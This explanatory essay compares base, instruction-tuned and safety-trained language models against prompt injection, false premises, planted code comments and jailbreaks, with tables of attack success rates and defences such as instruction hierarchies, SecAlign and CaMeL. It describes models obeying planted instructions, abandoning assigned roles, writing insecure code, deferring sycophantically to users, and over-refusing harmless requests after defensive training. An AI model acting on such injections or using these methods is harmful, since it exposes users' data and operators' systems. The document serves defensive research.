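Suppose Brightwell tried each version on the same four attacks: a claim signed by a supposed senior manager, a forum post about a ten-year warranty, an order enquiry worded to fetch other people's records, and a request for a buyer's address presented as fiction.

The base model only continues text. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* notes that the original GPT-3 often answered a question by repeating it or writing variations on it, and that base models show no particular tendency to refuse. The customer who wants an address therefore has no refusal to get past. Brightwell's privacy rule is just earlier text that makes some continuations more likely. The order enquiry would often fail, but only because the model might never write a valid query.

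An attacker can still steer a base model with examples. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) links the weakness of language models to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. A base model given a few English sentences with French translations will translate the next one. Similarly, if the prompt contains a few invented conversations in which a help desk gives out addresses, the model will probably give out an address too.

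Once the model has learned to follow instructions, the attacker can give it a command. The order enquiry becomes dangerous because the model can now write the query and tends to follow instructions in the text. The manager's signature probably works better too, because the model has learned to satisfy whoever is asking. The attacker still doesn't need the fiction, because this version would answer a plain request for harmful material.

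Safety training gives the attacker something to circumvent. Jailbreaks that exploit conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness work only because training instilled both. But the forum post and the signature don't look harmful, so a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests does little to stop either.

### Matched pairs point both ways

Three experiments compared base models with versions that had been through further training.

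| Model | What counted as a success for the attacker | Base | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Calling a function named in a planted instruction | 9.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Same | 2.4% | 69.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | Same | 14.3% | 90.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Same | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Abandoning a customer-service role | 65% | 28% |
| Ten coding models, group averages | Writing vulnerable code after a planted comment | 86.5% | 84.5% |

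The first four rows come from *Render Before Reading* (2026), in which Zhang, Baroian and colleagues hid instructions in documents a user had supplied. The Qwen3-4B result is from *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), by Wen, Liu and colleagues, and the coding result is from *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), by Munir, Quinzan and Roberts.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the attacks require different things of the model. A function call has a strict format that a base model may not have learned. Abandoning a role takes no skill, and a base model tends to follow the latest text, so training it to keep to its role helps. In the coding test, the model had to complete code around a planted comment specifying something insecure. Programmers' comments usually describe the code that follows, so a model needs no instruction training to follow one. Without planted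 comments, the models wrote vulnerable code in only 1.7% to 5.1% of cases, though on different tasks.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their comparison is only correlational, because a base model and its released successor differ in everything the developer did in between. In a better test, they sent the planted instructions as pictures of text, and the trained Qwen3.5-9B obeyed only 4.8% of the time, although it could clearly write the function call. They attribute this to models learning to obey instructions from text while treating images mainly as things to describe.

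To check this, they fine-tuned three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions rendered as images. The training data contained no attacks, yet injections delivered as images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often afterwards. Better reading of the images is unlikely to explain the increase, since the part of each model that processes images stayed frozen. This is the strongest evidence that training a model to follow instructions through a channel makes attacks through that channel more effective.

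Models seem able to recognise an attack before any further training. Wen and colleagues found that a simple classifier could perfectly separate injections from ordinary questions using the activations of the base Qwen3-4B, as early as the first layer. Further training changed how often the model followed the injections.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Developers now teach models to rank instructions by source, to close the route for attacks that instruction training opened. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described an early method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts in which lower-ranked text conflicted with higher-ranked text. The model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text, or to refuse if that was impossible. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks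 improved by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, improved on a defence called StruQ, which trained a model by minimising

−log p(y_w | x)

where x is a prompt containing an injection and y_w is the answer to the legitimate instruction. This makes the right answer likelier but doesn't directly discourage y_l, the answer that obeys the injection. SecAlign trains on both answers and teaches the model to prefer y_w. Handwritten injections then never succeeded, and computer-optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, whereas one optimised attack had beaten StruQ more than half the time. These early figures are now mainly of historical interest, because both the models and the attacks have changed.

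Later papers report similar gains on newer models. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), attack success against Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while the share of legitimate tasks the model completed fell from 89.7% to 87.6%. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) divides the prompt into blocks and trains the model to act only on those that a pointer marks as executable. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate of injections in tool results fell from 52.8% to 3.1%, and the mathematics score fell by 4.5 points. *SecPO* (2026) trains a model to resist injections that a program keeps optimising against the model's current version.

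OpenAI's newer training data appears in *IH-Challenge*, where Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) state the ranking as a rule. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Take the system, developer, user and tool messages in that order, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy message i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is left, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If Brightwell's system prompt rules out giving away addresses, the model has no permissible way to answer a customer who demands one, so it ignores the demand. A request to answer in Spanish conflicts with nothing, so the model follows it. Read literally, the rule of ignoring only conflicting instructions would also let the model obey a forum post telling it to praise a certain descaling powder, unless Brightwell has forbidden such recommendations. Wallace and colleagues' original training was stricter and taught the model to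 ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks that a program could grade, while an attacking model searched for messages that would make it fail. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, it rose from 44% to 100%. They then paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success:

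| Model | Tasks on which an attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After the new training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After the new training, with a second model checking replies | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training hardly changed the model's scores on science and mathematics, but it lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference from 0.46 to 0.40. Part of the training data consisted of harmless requests that looked forbidden. Leaving these out made the model slightly more robust but lowered its helpfulness score on sensitive requests from 0.773 to 0.613.

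Ranking also makes forged or misapplied labels more useful to attackers because, as *When Context Gets Root* explains, a trained model gives more weight to text with a privileged label.

### Prompt injection in 2026

Zhang and colleagues also tested finished models on AgentDojo. The fixed attacks in the table are seven standard wordings, and a case counts as a success if any of them works. The adaptive attacks cover only the banking tasks and pool results from two search programs and seven experts who spent 144 hours attacking the models.

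| Model | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.8% | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.5% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.8% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 83.1% | Not tested |

Haiku 4.5 looks almost immune to the fixed attacks but almost defenceless against the adaptive ones. The adaptive column shows a worst case, because the researchers replayed every attack they had found against every model and needed only one to work. Still, a company that chose a model from the fixed results alone would badly misjudge Haiku. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 held up much better, but neither was safe. Their developers have since released newer top models, and some open models have also improved.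 *RAISED* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-27B as hard to attack with prompt injection on AgentDojo, even without any added defence.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in a harder setting, as agents that could run any shell command. The researchers planted instructions in files, file names and terminal output while the models worked through long computing tasks. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. No model refused outright in more than 1% of runs, so refusals accounted for almost none of the failed attacks. The paper also cites a 2026 competition-scale test in which attackers beat all 13 models they tried.

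### Accepting a false premise

Ranking instructions does little against false information such as the ten-year warranty, because it contains no instructions. Training may even make models trust retrieved text too much. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) suggests that tools are usually right in training examples, so models may learn to treat tool results as true.

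Training a model to be helpful can have a similar effect on how it treats what users say. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that training on human feedback encourages sycophancy, because assuming that the user is right makes an answer seem more helpful. In *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues tested this with requests that treated one drug as two, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for acetaminophen. The models could match the names almost perfectly when asked directly.

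| Model | Refused, plain request | Refused when told it could refuse and should recall the facts first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama3-70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Llama3-8B | At most 3 of 50 | At least 33 of 50, without giving the right reason |

Prompting therefore fixed most of the fault in the larger models, but the operator has to know in advance which facts the model should recall. Fine-tuning depends less on this knowledge. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on 300 illogical requests about drugs, then tested them on cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and it gave the right reason in 79 of them. Llama3-8B's refusals rose from 30 to 99. Both models also improved on requests about writers, singers and places known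 by two names.

The fine-tuned models refused some valid requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 and Llama3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues describe this as a balance between safety and usefulness and note that the models explained their refusals. Refusing a quarter or more of valid requests seems a serious drawback in a medical assistant, though 20 requests are too few to measure the rate precisely.

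The study tested no base models, so it doesn't show that alignment made this attack possible. A base model would probably also continue a text about the two drugs as if they were different, even though it isn't trained to be helpful. It seems that alignment didn't prevent the attack, but a small amount of further training largely did. Newer models may also be better at rejecting false premises, as all six chatbots in NPR's test corrected the one about the Kyiv monastery.

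### Alignment or capability?

All these comparisons may confuse alignment with capability. A model that can't write a function call can't be tricked into writing one, and a model that is good at carrying out complicated requests may also be good at carrying out complicated malicious ones.

Weak models sometimes look safe because they struggle to carry out instructions, including an attacker's. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 0%, but it completed only 2 of 40 legitimate tasks, partly because it wrote out plans in prose instead of choosing a tool in the required format. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) suggests the same may be true of Gemma3-4B, which resisted attacks better than Qwen3-4B but also completed less of its work. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found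 that every attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, while models fine-tuned with the JATMO method were 4 to 10 times less vulnerable. It concluded that models that follow instructions better also follow malicious instructions better.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, the attack success rates before defensive training were 26.7% for Qwen3.6-27B and 3.4% for Qwen3-4B, an eightfold difference. Dividing each rate by the share of legitimate tasks the model could complete (89.7% and 43.3%) roughly corrects for capability and gives 29.8% and 7.9%, less than a fourfold difference. Capability therefore seems to explain part of the gap but not all of it, although completing the user's tasks is an imperfect measure of the ability to carry out the attacker's.

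Among strong models, capability explains much less. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every legitimate AgentDojo task, yet the fixed attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time against one and 83.1% against the other. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.28 between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If that figure includes all 19 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.20, so it is unclear from these data whether more capable models are easier or harder to inject. A plausible guess is that weak models resist because they aren't competent enough to carry out the attack, while some strong models resist because of their training.

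An experiment could separate the two:

1. Take one base model and train several copies on equal amounts of data. One copy learns only formats, such as how to write a valid function call. Another also learns to follow instructions, a third adds refusals, and a fourth adds ranking by source.
2. Have a legitimate user ask each copy for the actions an attacker would want, and keep only the actions that every copy can perform.
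3. Plant requests for those same actions in documents, and measure how often each copy obeys.

The quantity of interest is

P(obeys the planted request | can perform the action for its user)

If the copy trained only on formats rarely obeys and the instruction-following copy often does, then learning to follow instructions is responsible. Repeating the experiment with base models of several sizes would show how much capability adds. The fine-tuning on image instructions comes closest to this design, because it changed what the models obey while leaving most of their abilities unchanged.

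### Why training can't secure connected software

Alignment can make a model less likely to write a harmful command, but it doesn't stop connected software from running one. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeed only 0.4% of the time, but if attempts are independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 173 of them. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the improved GPT-5 Mini, whose weights stayed fixed, and the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

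Some hostile code never triggers a refusal. This includes programs hidden in model files and security flaws in code that a model writes for a developer, which often look like ordinary lines. In a single demonstration reported by Munir and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to let users set their own administrator rights, but wrote the same flaw when the request appeared as a to-do comment in unfinished code. In their measured tests on other models, the best method of screening finished code missed about a third of the vulnerable results.

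Restricting data flow puts the protection in ordinary software instead. In systems such as CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, such as looking up an order, searching the forum for a fault and replying. A second model, which has no tools, reads the forum posts and returns a value, such as the name of a spare part. The software tracks where that value came from and can block its use as an email address or in a database command. An instruction planted in a post may change the name of the part, but it can't add a step to the plan.

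This protects Brightwell from strangers on the forum even when the second model follows their instructions. It protects much less against a dishonest customer, because the plan is based on the customer's own request, so Brightwell still needs to restrict each customer to their own orders. It also doesn't prevent false or biased answers, since the plan can run as intended and still return a false warranty period. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest of these designs guarantee only the flow of control and data, and that the model is no better at telling instructions from data.

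The restriction also rules out some legitimate work. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions, and those steps are hard to plan before reading the notice. Zhang and colleagues add that these systems take a lot of work to build and integrate.

The paper's alternative is to send all untrusted text to the model as images, which needs only a small change to the software. This cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 97.6% to 9.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Running costs rose by 26% to 55%, and the share of programming tasks solved fell by 9 to 10 percentage points for two of three models, because editing code requires copying it exactly. The defense also depends on models continuing to learn to follow instructions mainly from text, so it is useful as an extra layer but can't replace restrictions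 on what the software will do.

### Four routes at three stages

Entries marked "measured" come from experiments on models at that stage, and entries marked "inferred" follow from how the training works. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the percentages in a row are not directly comparable.

| Route | Base model | Trained to follow instructions | Also trained to refuse and to rank sources |
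|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a bias | **Inferred:** favours whatever the surrounding text makes likelier | **Inferred:** defers more to the person asking | **Measured:** badges, self-praise and prestige still sway choices |
| Introducing false information | **Inferred:** continues from the false premise | **Inferred:** answers the question without challenging the premise | **Measured:** GPT-4o accepted all 50 false premises about drugs, but at most 3 with better prompting |
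| Getting malicious code written or run | **Measured:** vulnerable code in 86.5% of completions after a planted comment | **Measured:** 84.5% in the same test, with models that had only light safety training | **Measured:** 3.2% to 41.9% of attacks on agents with a command line succeeded, depending on the model |
| Circumventing a policy | **Measured:** Qwen3-4B abandoned its assigned role in 65% of attacks; it had no trained refusals to circumvent | **Inferred:** follows the operator's rules until someone gives a conflicting order | **Measured:** the finished Qwen3-4B abandoned its role in 28% of attacks, and testers still jailbreak much newer models |
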